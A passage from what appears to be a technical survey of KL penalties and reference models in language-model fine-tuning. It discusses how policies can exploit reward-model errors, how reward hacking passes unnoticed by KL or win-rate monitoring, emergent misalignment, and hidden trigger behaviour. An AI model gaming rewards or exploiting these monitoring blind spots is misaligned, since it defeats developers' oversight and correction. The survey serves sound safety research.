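With the heavy tail, larger errors produce the same gain with less KL divergence. In the bottom row, 9,999 answers in 10,000 are as good or bad as before, so true quality hardly changes. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. This result can fail when error depends on quality. Suppose a reward model is accurate on very good and very bad answers but noisy on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers with large positive errors, and strong optimisation selects those. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence of this kind explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality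 fall.

Scores from two open reward models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B, looked light-tailed on most tests, though Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for adversarial text found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But it was so improbable under Llama 2 that using it in 1 per cent of answers would add about 13 nats of KL and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't rule out exploits that raise the score more for the same KL.

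The theorem shows that these policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. A reward with an upper and lower limit rules them out, so this failure doesn't affect win-rate rewards or the capped claim-count ratio. However, limits can cause problems where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with clipped rewards, which would have no more reason to avoid a huge loss than a moderate one.

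### A reference that only predicts good behaviour

A frozen language model only predicts what people would write, so it gives some probability to anything they might write, including cheating. A policy that sometimes cheats can therefore have a finite KL divergence from the model, although its divergence from a person who never cheats would be infinite.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a policy can be close to a reference model that imitates a trusted person without being close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, while the reference model and the policy both take it 1 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is zero from the policy to the reference model and only 0.01 nats from the person to the reference model, but it is infinite from the policy to the person.

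Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. The argument runs as follows:

1. Some simple event has never happened in the data.
2. The data therefore can't distinguish a person who will behave as usual after the event from one who will start maximising reward.
3. The explanation with the switch is longer only by the description of the event and the new goal, so the imitator must still give it some weight.
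4. A policy can make the switch at a KL cost limited by that extra length.

If the extra description takes 20 bits, the total KL divergence is at most about 14 nats, however long the new behaviour lasts. More data helps only by reducing the number of simple events that have never happened, which takes extremely long. The theorem matters for safety if near-maximal reward requires bad behaviour and the policy can find that behaviour. No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument in practice.

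In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the policy wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral, an open-weight model, wrote the student's. Mixtral was also the reference model. The reward was higher when the student's replies sounded more positive. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune because either the policy found a strategy whose reward outweighed the penalty, or the penalty prevented any learning. The researchers therefore gave the policy a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

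The policy learned to write empty lines as the teacher, because the student then tended to reply with an empty line, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL came from the first few empty lines, because Mixtral then predicted that more would follow. With 20 nats, the policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the original model's teacher in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89 per cent with the 20-nat policy.

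A KL budget of 10 nats is enough for a policy to always show a behaviour that the reference model shows in one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Mixtral, the reference model, overestimated how likely this was, and the policy exploited the error. But this was a raw pretrained model, and an instruction-tuned one might give silence a much lower probability.

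Making conversations longer without raising the total KL budget didn't make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more frequent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence of an episode rather than the average per token. The average can be low even if the model switches to bad behaviour, because the switch adds a lot of divergence but the long stretch of bad behaviour after it adds little.

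The KL penalty is much better suited to preventing gibberish than to preventing well-written reward hacking. Gibberish receives a large penalty because almost every token is improbable under the reference model. At 5 nats per token, 200 tokens add up to 1,000 nats. A harmful plan written in fluent prose may add a few nats where the text commits to the plan and very little afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference model. It would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the data assigns to it. These probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder would be the probability of asking a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a KL penalty for departing from this model is at least as strict as one for departing from the trusted person's behavior. Nobody has found a practical way to compute the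 model.

### Penalising rare behaviour more heavily

Laidlaw and colleagues also keep the policy near a frozen model but measure the distance differently. They call a reward a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward on the reference model's behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy gets a lower true reward than the reference model.

Their guarantee uses the χ² divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the policy's behaviour:

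true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the reference model. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference model. Training on the proxy minus a suitable χ² penalty raises this lower bound, though it may not be possible to raise it above zero. Using the formula also requires an estimate of r, for example from human ratings of a sample of the reference model's answers.

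The χ² divergence rises much more than KL when rare behaviour becomes more common. If a behaviour goes from 1 answer in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the KL divergence is only 0.036 nats, but χ² is 0.98. In the heavy-tailed example above, χ² is about 100,000 in the top row and 10 million in the bottom row, so a χ² penalty grows as the exploit gets more extreme. More generally, no policy can raise the average reward by more than √χ² standard deviations, if the reward's standard deviation under the reference model is finite.

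Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the situations the two policies reach, as well as their choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. The table shows the true reward in thousands; higher is better.

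| Penalty | True reward |
|---|---|
| None | −599.0 |
| KL on choices | −73.4 |
| χ² on choices | −74.8 |
| KL on situations and choices | −48.9 |
| χ² on situations and choices | −47.6 |
| Reference policy, no training | −72.6 |

Almost all the improvement over the reference policy came from including the situations the policy encounters, and switching from KL to χ² added little. Including situations makes no difference for a chatbot that writes a single answer, because its choices don't lead to new ones. In that setting, χ² gave a true reward of 16.94 and KL gave 16.81, a small difference given the variation between runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect including situations to matter more for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

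### Changing the reward instead

With any of these penalties, training still maximises the same faulty score, but over a smaller range of policies. Wang, Liu and Blanchet argue that staying near the reference model can help, but also suppresses useful improvement and obscures the question of what the policy should optimise. They change the reward signal instead.

Their method assumes that the true rewards for a prompt differ from the learned rewards by at most δ in total. It looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. A policy's regret is the gap between its reward and the best policy's, measured under the true rewards. Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0. With δ = 0.5, the method always picks the top answer, because an error of that size couldn't change the order. With δ = 2, the second answer might really be the best, so the method splits the probability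 75 to 25 between the top two and gives the third none.

This split does not depend on how often the frozen model wrote each answer, whereas a KL penalty would favour the answers it wrote most often. In training, the method adds a bonus to the reward of answers that score well but have a low probability under the policy. It uses the frozen model separately, to adjust δ, which grows with the policy's KL divergence from that model because the learned scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from it.

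On a benchmark with a gold reward model, the method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic method, which guards against the lowest possible reward instead of the largest regret, reached only 0.79. Like the other gold-model experiments, this one is weakened by its use of a model's scores instead of human ratings. The method also depends on the choice of δ. If δ is smaller than the reward model's real errors, the policy can still exploit them, and if δ is much too large, the policy chooses almost at random.

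## Whether staying close prevents drift or hides it

A KL penalty discourages every kind of change, not only reward hacking. Developers use it to protect a model's abilities and safety training, and they can also use the KL divergence to measure how much the model has changed. These two uses need separate evidence, because a penalty may reduce unwanted drift even if the KL value is a poor measure of the drift that remains.

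Most experiments on prevention use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate stored answers. The KL term compares the model with its frozen reference on that stored text instead of on answers the model writes itself, so the results apply only partly to reinforcement learning.

### Emergent misalignment and the KL defence

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on bad data in one narrow domain makes a model behave badly far outside that domain.

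Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model prevents this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful answers: insecure code, and bad legal, medical and security advice. They asked each model eight general questions in three formats, and GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if its alignment score was below 30 and its coherence score was above 50. The table shows the results for the smaller model, without and with a penalty of weight 0.1.

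| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% → 0.4% | 51.6% → 25.7% |
| Legal | 25.3% → 2.2% | 22.7% → 8.7% |
| Medical | 19.8% → 1.6% | 51.7% → 35.8% |
| Security | 26.3% → 2.0% | 16.8% → 6.6% |

The penalty removed about 90% of the broad misalignment on every dataset. Incoherent answers also became much rarer, so the misaligned answers didn't just turn into garbled text that wasn't counted as misaligned.

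The narrow behaviour also became a third to two-thirds less common. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback, because a company that lets customers fine-tune its models may want to allow narrow changes that do little harm.

The penalty also blocked some harmless learning. On arithmetic puzzles in which the symbols +, −, × and ÷ had swapped meanings, ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy. With the penalty, the model stayed at 0 to 1 per cent, the same as before training. But on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, accuracy rose from 0 to 44.6 per cent with the penalty and to 41.6 per cent without it.

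The original model's confidence may explain the difference, though Kaczér and colleagues didn't test this. The model gives almost all its probability to answers that treat + as addition, so learning a new meaning requires giving high probability to tokens that had almost none, which incurs a large KL penalty. In Faroese its next-token predictions are probably less certain, so changing them incurs a smaller penalty.

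They ran one small reinforcement learning test, using GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. A penalty with β = 0.1 lowered final accuracy from 90.7 to 87.7 per cent. The test measured only how much the penalty hinders learning, so it doesn't show whether the penalty prevents emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning.

A more targeted defence did better overall. Kaczér and colleagues mixed in an extra 5 per cent of safe examples, chosen because misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than the aligned model did. Broad misalignment fell to between 0.3 and 1.5 per cent, while the narrow behaviour stayed near its original level. But answers were less coherent than with the KL penalty.

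The protection may also last only as long as the penalty does. Kaczér and colleagues cite a study by Soligo and colleagues (2026) in which a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment returned after a little training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment occurs because general misalignment takes a smaller change to the weights than misalignment in one domain, and is more stable. If so, the penalty suppresses general misalignment while it is applied but doesn't make it less likely afterward.

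Measurements of emergent misalignment are also fragile. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to fix a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the effect disappeared when the experimenters evened out the lengths of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. When Kaczér and colleagues had GPT-4o rescore a subset of their answers, the scores changed but the defences kept the same ranking. A 90% reduction on four datasets is probably real, but the exact rates come from single runs.

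### Drift from ordinary training

Training on harmless data also changes a model's behaviour. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on mathematics or programming and measured 15 aspects of alignment, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and acceptance of correction. Supervised fine-tuning changed the scores by 5.0 percentage points on average and GRPO by 1.5.

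The study then added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning for two of the models. The table covers 112 comparisons with the original models. In it, "equivalent" means a statistical test ruled out a change of more than 5 points.

| KL weight β | Average change, in points | Shifted | Equivalent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
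| 0.5 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

A weak penalty had little effect, and the strongest halved the average change in scores. Even then, fewer than half of the scores could be shown to be close to the starting model's. The penalty pulled scores back towards the starting model's whether fine-tuning had made them worse or better, so it also undid some improvements.

None of these penalties reduced drift in supervised fine-tuning to GRPO's level. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) suggest why. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO without a KL penalty. At similar performance on the new task, the GRPO models kept nearly all of their old abilities, while the supervised models lost a substantial part of theirs.

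Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than supervised training because it learns by making some of the policy's own answers more probable and others less, which favours solutions close to the starting model. Training on stored answers can move a model much further away. Researchers tested this explanation by training a small network to tell odd digits from even ones, using labels chosen to keep the KL divergence from the starting model as low as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so distance from the starting model seems to matter more than the training method.

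The reproduction of Chen and colleagues' factuality method fits this pattern, since almost all of its decline on TruthfulQA came from the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning therefore probably causes less drift for a KL penalty to prevent than these supervised experiments suggest. It can still produce bad behaviour if the reward favours it.

### A penalty that fades during training

A penalty may not have to last for the whole run. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied how a model picks up another model's traits from apparently unrelated data. They instructed a teacher model to favour an animal, such as the wolf, and had it write number sequences or solutions to mathematics problems. They removed any mention of the animal from this text, then used it to train a student model with the same starting weights as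 the teacher. The student often became more likely to name that animal as its favourite.

The KL weight stayed at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then fell steadily to zero. Across five models trained on mathematics solutions, the probability of naming the animal rose by an average of 0.9 percentage points with the penalty, compared with 3.3 without it. Accuracy on mathematics problems still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. The penalty reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy gain more, by 7.3 points.

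A penalty applied early in training gave a better trade-off between learning the task and avoiding the trait than a constant penalty did. A penalty applied only late in training did worse than either.

This seems to conflict with Soligo and colleagues' finding that misalignment returned once the penalty was removed. The difference in training data may explain the conflict, because training on harmful advice rewards misbehaviour directly on every example, whereas number sequences carry only a faint trace of the teacher's preference. The measurements differ too. Yanagisawa and colleagues averaged the trait over checkpoints from the whole run, including the period of full penalty, so a low average doesn't prove that the trait stayed low at the end.

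### What KL on the training prompts leaves out

During reinforcement learning, the training program calculates the KL divergence from the frozen model on answers to the training prompts. A run on mathematics problems therefore measures drift only on mathematics, although the same weights also determine how the model answers medical questions and whether it refuses dangerous requests.

Shenfeld and colleagues give the best reason to think this figure is still useful. In their experiments, KL divergence on the new task predicted how much the model forgot on other tasks. A fitted curve explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting for the small digit network and 71 per cent for language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker correlation across its own models, methods and datasets. It was 0.52, or about 27 per cent of the variation, and a larger KL divergence did not always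 come with more forgetting.

A guarantee requires KL measured on the prompts of interest. *TMS* (2026) proves that, for any score between 0 and 1:

change in average score ≤ average over prompts of √(2·KL)

Both sides refer to the same set of prompts, and KL is totaled over a whole answer. At 0.005 nats per answer, the average score can change by at most 0.1. At 0.5 nats the limit is 1, which excludes no possible change. A KL measured on mathematics prompts does not limit the change in medical answers.

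*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) shows that the same training can reduce accuracy much more on one task than on another. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B with a version of DPO on questions about company filings and tested three skills. On extracting details from a passage, the KL divergence levelled off at 0.082 nats per token, and accuracy fell by only 0.55 points. On sorting requests into five categories, accuracy fell by 30 points.

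Yuan notes that the KL figure may understate drift on the other tasks, and a related measurement supports this. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 0.15 nats per token on extraction and by 1.47 on sorting. Checking the sorting prompts would therefore have revealed the problem.

A model's KL divergence can also vary widely between prompts. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with GRPO, with an instruction-tuned model of the same size. The KL divergence per answer was 8 on questions about current events, 19 on ethics questions and 346 on prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. Long answers account for some of this spread.

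A model can also drift in the probability it assigns to the user's question, which an ordinary KL penalty ignores. Zhou, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma*, tracked KL on both questions and answers during GRPO training on mathematics. KL on the answers stayed nearly flat while KL on the questions kept rising.

Average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 27.4 to 33.6 per cent when training penalised drift on the questions instead of the answers and gave more weight to typical questions. Because the two changes were made together, the gain doesn't show that drift on the questions was harmful. Users rarely need a model to predict their questions, but the result does show that a model can keep changing on the questions when the usual penalty measures only the answers.

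A KL penalty can still protect behaviour on prompts it wasn't calculated on. Kaczér and colleagues calculated theirs only on the narrow training data, and it reduced misalignment on general questions too. Limited coverage is therefore a bigger problem when KL is used to measure drift than when it is used as a penalty to prevent it.

### How an average conceals rare changes

As in the earlier 0.036-nat example, a rare behaviour can become a hundred times as common and hardly change the average. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use a standard rule to split the KL divergence into parts, which makes the problem clearer. If a failure has probability q under the original model and P under the new one, then:

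KL = d(P, q) + P·K_fail + (1 − P)·K_other

- d(P, q) is the cost of changing how often the failure occurs.
- K_fail measures how much the wording of failing answers has changed.
- K_other measures how much the wording of all other answers has changed.

Suppose training raises the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. This increase adds only d(P, q) = 0.0036 nats to the KL divergence. If training has also changed the style of ordinary answers by 10 nats, the total is about 10 whether or not failures have become a hundred times as common. The KL divergence mostly reflects changes in typical answers, so it is a poor way to detect an increase in rare failures.

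Averaging over tokens can also hide drift. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. At most token positions, often more than 80 per cent and up to 98 per cent, the next-token probabilities were almost identical before and after training, yet the trained models performed very differently from the originals. If the probabilities stay the same at 98 positions in 100 and diverge by 2 nats at each of the other two, the average divergence is 0.04 nats per token. The tokens at those two positions may determine whether the model refuses a request or which method it uses to solve a problem.

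Rare failures are also difficult to count directly. In one example from Reichherzer and colleagues, a model completes code that has to compare two secret values safely. In two thousand attempts, the original and fine-tuned models each usually produce no unsafe answer. With 95 per cent confidence, that result rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 670. Showing that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer took a few hundred thousand attempts.

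### The same distance for better or worse

KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, not whether the new behaviour is better. Kini and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with reasoning models made by GRPO, by supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, or by distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers. The results in the table are for prompts that tend to provoke toxic text.

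| Model | KL from the instruction-tuned model | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0 | 17.7% |
| Distillation | 357 | 20.3% |
| GRPO | 346 | 31.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 474 | 41.9% |

Distillation and GRPO moved the model about equally far in KL, but toxicity rose by 2.6 points with one and by 13.7 with the other. The comparison is rough, because each KL value comes from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model, while the toxicity scores are averages over several models. Kini and colleagues also find that the models with the largest KL values tend to have the sharpest declines, as supervised fine-tuning does here. So a very large KL value is a reason to investigate, but models with similar values may still behave differently.

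The order of the models in the formula also matters. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) points out that the usual form responds mainly to new behaviour, while the reversed form responds mainly to lost behaviour.

Suppose the reference model includes a safety warning in 10 per cent of its answers to a prompt, and the policy never does. If nothing else changes, the usual KL divergence, KL(policy‖reference), is −log 0.9, or 0.105 nats, but the reversed form, KL(reference‖policy), is infinite. Shenfeld and colleagues used the reversed form to predict forgetting, so their results don't automatically apply to the usual form, which most reinforcement learning programs record.

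### Why a stable win rate reveals even less

A steady win rate against the frozen model has the same weaknesses. It covers only the prompts in the comparison, and rare changes barely affect it. If one answer in 1,000 turns from harmless to dangerous, the win rate falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.1 points.

A win rate also combines every kind of change into one number. A policy could keep winning 55 per cent of comparisons while its formatting improves and its refusals weaken. The judge may not even assess what has changed, particularly if it is instructed to ignore accuracy.

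A win rate is worse than KL divergence at showing whether two models behave the same way. A KL divergence of exactly zero means that they behave identically on the prompts tested, whereas a win rate of 50 per cent can come from identical models or from two very different ones that the judge rates equally. This follows from how a win rate works, and none of the drift studies here tested it directly.

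### Finding the change that remains

Developers who use a frozen reference can run a better test with the models they already have, by giving the old and new models the same prompts. Those prompts should include tasks that training didn't cover. Kini and colleagues recommend reporting KL on prompts related to safety, privacy and bias, alongside direct measures of behaviour.

Some test prompts should also share features with the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three other defences against emergent misalignment, including diluting the bad data with good data. Each seemed to work on standard tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Such cues are hard to predict, so any fixed set of prompts can miss some of them. The study did not test a KL penalty, so it is still unknown whether that defence also leaves hidden triggers.

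A test that finds no change should also state how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, builds this into the measurement:

1. The same model answers every question twice. The true difference is zero, so the measured difference shows how much is noise. In Kaplan's tests it was typically about 3 percentage points.
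2. The old and new models answer the same questions, and the analysis compares their answers question by question.
3. The report gives the smallest change that the test would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. Halving it takes four times as many questions.
4. If the test finds no change, the report gives the range within which the true change probably lies.

Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share of harmful answers. In one comparison, the test could detect a change as small as 3.2 points in how often the model declined extra resources or power, but it could detect a change in how often the model refused harmful requests only if that change was at least 14.7 points. A result of "no significant change" in refusals would therefore be weak evidence that the model's refusals had stayed the same.

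In the same experiments, the measured drift depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning on, a model trained on 75 per cent harmful answers scored only 1.2 points lower for declining extra resources or power than after training on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower. A developer who tests only the default setting could miss almost all of this drift.

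Results also need to be broken down by category. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score for seven aspects of behaviour didn't change, although two of them had clearly shifted. Elcock and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning raised 28 of 60 scores and lowered 30, with changes ranging from −26 to +18 points. Averaging the signed changes would cancel out much of this movement.

*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) compares 213 fine-tuned models from a public library with their original versions. Each model answered 1,523 safety prompts in 13 categories, and a judge scored from 1 to 5 how far each answer complied with a harmful request. For each category, the team subtracted the original model's average score from the fine-tuned model's. They used these differences to train add-on modules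 that let a fine-tuned model describe how its own behaviour has changed. The method also worked on models and categories not seen in training, and the team suggests it as a lightweight first check before full testing.

Checking many categories produces false alarms. Even if nothing has changed, 13 independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level have a 49 per cent chance of producing at least one, so a surprising result needs a second test on new prompts.

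Scoring rules can create false alarms too. In Yuan's study, accuracy on extraction seemed to fall to 62 per cent partway through training. Most of the answers marked wrong differed only in form, such as "1" instead of "Item 1", and accuracy was 99 per cent once the scoring allowed for these differences.

Reichherzer and colleagues avoid most of the sampling needed to measure a rare failure by first making it common. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to each token's log-probability, going past the original model until the failure appears often. They count failures in one batch of about 1,000 answers, use the token probabilities to estimate how quickly the rate falls as the reversal weakens, and extrapolate back to the real models. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct count, and the method worked for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000. The failure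 must be clearly defined in advance. The study looked at failures that fine-tuning had made rarer, so measuring a failure that it made more common would presumably require amplifying the change instead of reversing it.

Yanagisawa and colleagues found that unwanted traits could rise sharply and then fall again during training. Checking only the final model would miss the rise, which is a problem if the developer releases an earlier checkpoint.

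All of these tests measure change from the reference model, so they can't show whether that model was any good. In one of Kini and colleagues' privacy tests, the prompt contained personal details and examples that encouraged disclosing them. The instruction-tuned models revealed the details 96.5 per cent of the time, and the distilled models 49.7 per cent. A policy that hadn't drifted from the instruction-tuned model would have kept the higher rate, and a test for drift would have flagged the improvement as a change. So developers also need to test the reference model against a fixed standard before training begins.

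## Replacing the frozen model during training

As the policy improves, a frozen reference becomes less useful. A win-rate reward saturates because the policy wins almost every comparison, and a KL penalty grows with the changes that made the policy better. Developers can replace the reference with a newer model partway through the run. This restores the learning signal, but rewards before and after the replacement are measured against different models.

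### Ways to update the reference

The simplest method is a periodic hard reset:

1. The policy trains for a number of steps against the current reference model.
2. The program copies the policy's weights into the reference model.
3. The KL divergence drops to zero, because the two models are now identical, and training continues.

If the reference model also writes comparison answers, the program has to generate new ones after each reset instead of only once.

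Updating the reference gradually avoids sudden jumps. After each training step, the program moves the reference model's weights a small fraction ε of the way towards the policy's. With ε = 0.01, the reference lags roughly 100 steps behind. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes Elastic Reset, a related method that resets the policy rather than the reference. It keeps a running average of the policy's weights, periodically sets the policy back to that average, and restarts the average from the original model. The reset experiments below all use hard resets of the reference.

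A win-rate reward can also use the policy as its own opponent. In one baseline that Wang and colleagues test in *RRC*, the current policy writes an extra answer to each prompt by always choosing the most probable next token. A judge then compares the policy's sampled answers with this one. The opponent improves with every update, so the policy can't become much better than it.

### NVIDIA's eight runs

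In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe a long training effort at NVIDIA that relied on hard resets. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and trained it on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following, all checked automatically. The effort took about 16,000 GPU-hours. They kept a KL penalty with a weight of only 0.0001 because it made training more stable and helped stop the policy from narrowing to a few kinds of answer.

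Even at that weight, they observed that the KL term could come to dominate the loss, so that the policy hardly changed. The formula they print for the penalty is K3, which may explain this. A token whose probability has fallen to a ten-thousandth of what it was adds almost 10,000 to K3, or about 1 after weighting.

The team responded by replacing the reference model with a recent copy of the policy. They also cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each update. They did this on no fixed schedule, mostly when validation scores fell or stopped improving.

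| Run | Main change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four of the five task types, 8,000-token limit | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again |
| 3 | Added instruction-following data | Answers suddenly grew longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop |
| 4 and 5 | Penalty for answers that didn't end properly | Answers became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
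| 6 and 7 | Two hard resets, 32 answers per prompt instead of 16 | Scores and answer lengths rose |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit, 16 answers per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger ones elsewhere |

The paper's summary reports final improvements over the starting model of 14.7 per cent in mathematics, 13.9 in coding, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 in logic puzzles. Its results section reports slightly different figures, such as 15.7 per cent for mathematics. The puzzle figure overstates the gain in reasoning because the starting model put its answers in the wrong format even on easy puzzles.

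The best evidence for resetting comes from the first run. When the team extended that run without a reset, the score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, and a reset restored the score. But *Scaling Up RL* resets the reference and the optimiser together, and some of the later resets coincided with other changes, such as larger groups. The results therefore don't show how much the new reference contributed.

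### What repeated resets add up to

Suppose each round of training reaches the KL optimum derived earlier, π_ref · exp(r/β) after rescaling. A reset makes this policy the new reference, so the next round applies the same factor again. Writing ∝ for "equal after rescaling":

- After round 1: π₁ ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β)
- After round 2: π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β) = π_ref · exp(2r/β)
- After round k: π_k ∝ π_ref · exp(k·r/β)

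The last line is also the optimum of a single round from the original model with weight β/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result, as do Zhang and Zhang (2026) in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. Zhang and Zhang add that with 0/1 rewards, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β).

The table shows this for a prompt that the original model answers correctly 10 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.39.

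| Round | Equivalent single-round β | Correct answers | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 86% | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 98% | 0.09 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 99.7% | 0.01 | 2.28 |

A training log normally records the KL divergence from the current reference. In round 4 it would show 0.01 nats, although the policy is 2.28 nats from the original model. The sum of the logged values, 0.87 nats, also understates this divergence.

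For rewards between 0 and 1, the earlier limit of e^(1/β) on changes in the odds between two answers applies to each round separately, so the limit after k rounds is e^(k/β), which grows without bound as k increases.

This matters most for rare tricks. In the earlier example, the original model used a trick once in 10,000 answers, and the optimal policy at β = 0.2 used it in 1.5 per cent. After one reset and another full round of training, the policy would use the trick in 69 per cent of its answers, and after a second reset and round, in 99.7 per cent. A developer who chose β to keep the trick rare would lose that protection at the first reset.

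Slow averaging doesn't restore the limit, because the policy's log-odds can still grow by ε/β per step, as fast as with a hard reset every 1/ε steps. This assumes that averaging the weights also averages the log-odds, which is roughly true for small changes.

### Would a smaller penalty do as well?

Resetting appears, from the algebra, to be just an indirect way of lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They used a gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training the ordinary reward models, and to evaluate the finished policies. They reset the reference model every 200 steps. The table shows how often each policy's summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries.

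| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Resets considerably helped three of the four models trained with GRPO, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one without them. Resets made little difference with DPO. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that this is because DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit.

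For the smaller Pythia model, they also tried lowering β while keeping the original reference model. No fixed β they tried worked as well as resets. They then divided β by the round number, so that each round had the same theoretical optimum as the corresponding round with resets. This did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

After 1,200 steps, a run with β = 0.06 and no resets had about the same learned reward as one with β = 0.3 and resets, roughly as the algebra predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold score. The quality of the final policy must therefore depend on the path training takes, not just on the learned reward it reaches. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the new reference keeps the policy close to the good region it found in the previous round, which a weaker penalty towards the original model doesn't do.

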